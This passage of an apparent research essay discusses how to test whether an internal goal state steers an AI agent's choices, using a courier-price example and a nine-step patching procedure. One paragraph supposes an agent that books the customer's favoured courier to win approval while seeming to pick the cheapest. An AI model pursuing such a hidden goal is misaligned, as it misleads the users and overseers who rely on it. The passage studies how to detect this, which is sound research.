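No finite set of tests can rule out stored answers, but they quickly become a less plausible explanation as the number of possible circumstances grows. With four couriers and prices from 1 cent to 50 euros, there are 5,000⁴, or about 600 trillion, price lists. An agent that had memorized half of them and guessed on the rest would be right 62.5% of the time, and would answer 20 randomly chosen lists correctly about once in 12,000 attempts. A shortcut is a more realistic alternative explanation than stored answers. An agent that compared only the whole euros would pass most random tests, so the experimenter should include lists where likely shortcuts fail, such as lists with prices of 4.10 and 4.90 euros.

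A harder objection is that a different goal may determine which courier the agent selects. Suppose one part of the network predicts which courier will please the customer, and the state for "cheapest" affects the booking only as evidence for that prediction. Customers who ask for the cheapest courier are usually pleased to get it, so the agent responds correctly to every change in price. The agent does compare couriers, and the comparison mediates the effect. But it selects a courier to win the customer's approval, and the state for "cheapest" has a role like that of the patient whose intentions the neurophysiologist reads.

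Defenders can reply that this calls for more variation, not a different method. The experimenter could introduce a customer who asks for the cheapest courier but has praised every booking with Birch, the more expensive one. An agent that pursues approval would book Birch. But this reply works only for rival explanations that someone has thought of. Examining the network's internal states can suggest others, for instance if the comparison uses a state that also tracks the customer's mood.

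Davidson was more pessimistic. He argued that if we could list conditions that excluded every deviant chain, we would have a strict law stating when an intentional action occurs, and he did not believe that such laws exist. Di Nucci's series of accidents also suggests that no list would be complete, since each new condition seems to allow a new exception. Both arguments count against a complete definition of guidance, but evidence can still support a limited claim without a strict law. One such claim is that the state for "cheapest" steers bookings among up to ten couriers when the prices are in the prompt.

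Varying the circumstances and intervening on the causal routes can together support the claim that a goal representation steers the computation over a stated range. They are weaker evidence that the model is acting intentionally, because the neurophysiologist and superhero examples show that a goal can match an outcome in great detail even when something else controls that outcome.

### An order for the tests

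An experimenter who wants to judge a claim of guidance could proceed in this order:

1. *State the claim.* Name the internal state, the goals it is supposed to represent, the range of circumstances and the output. Write down which output would serve each goal in each circumstance before running anything.
2. *Look for a total effect.* Patch the whole state from a run with the other goal. If nothing changes, try circumstances in which the goal would have to intervene, and check for routes that cancel, before concluding that the network does not use the state.
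3. *Separate the goal from the answer.* Patch the state from a run in which the other goal called for a different answer. If the output follows the other run's answer and not the receiving run's circumstances, the state holds a finished choice.
4. *Vary goals and circumstances together.* Use several similar goals and include circumstances where shortcuts would fail. Score each output by the goal it serves, and keep the results for each combination. If the effect of the goal stays the same when the circumstances should change it, the evidence points to a side channel.
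5. *Hold the goal fixed while the circumstances change.* If editing the prompt also alters the goal state, restore that state and repeat the test.
6. *Trace the selection.* Find the later states where the goal and the circumstances come together, and measure the pure and total indirect effects through them. Then copy in only the information about the circumstances from another run. The choice should change to whatever serves the unchanged goal.
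7. *Disturb the process.* In an agent that acts over several steps, change something after the first step. The correction should serve the current goal and should change when the experimenter switches the goal state.
8. *Test the best rival.* Construct cases where another goal, a familiar cue or an outside safeguard predicts a different output. If no such case is possible, report that the evidence supports both explanations.
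9. *Limit the conclusion.* If the state passes only steps 2 and 3, call it a cause of the output. If it also passes steps 4 to 6, say that it steers the computation in the circumstances tested, and report how it fared in the remaining tests and how much of its effect takes other routes.
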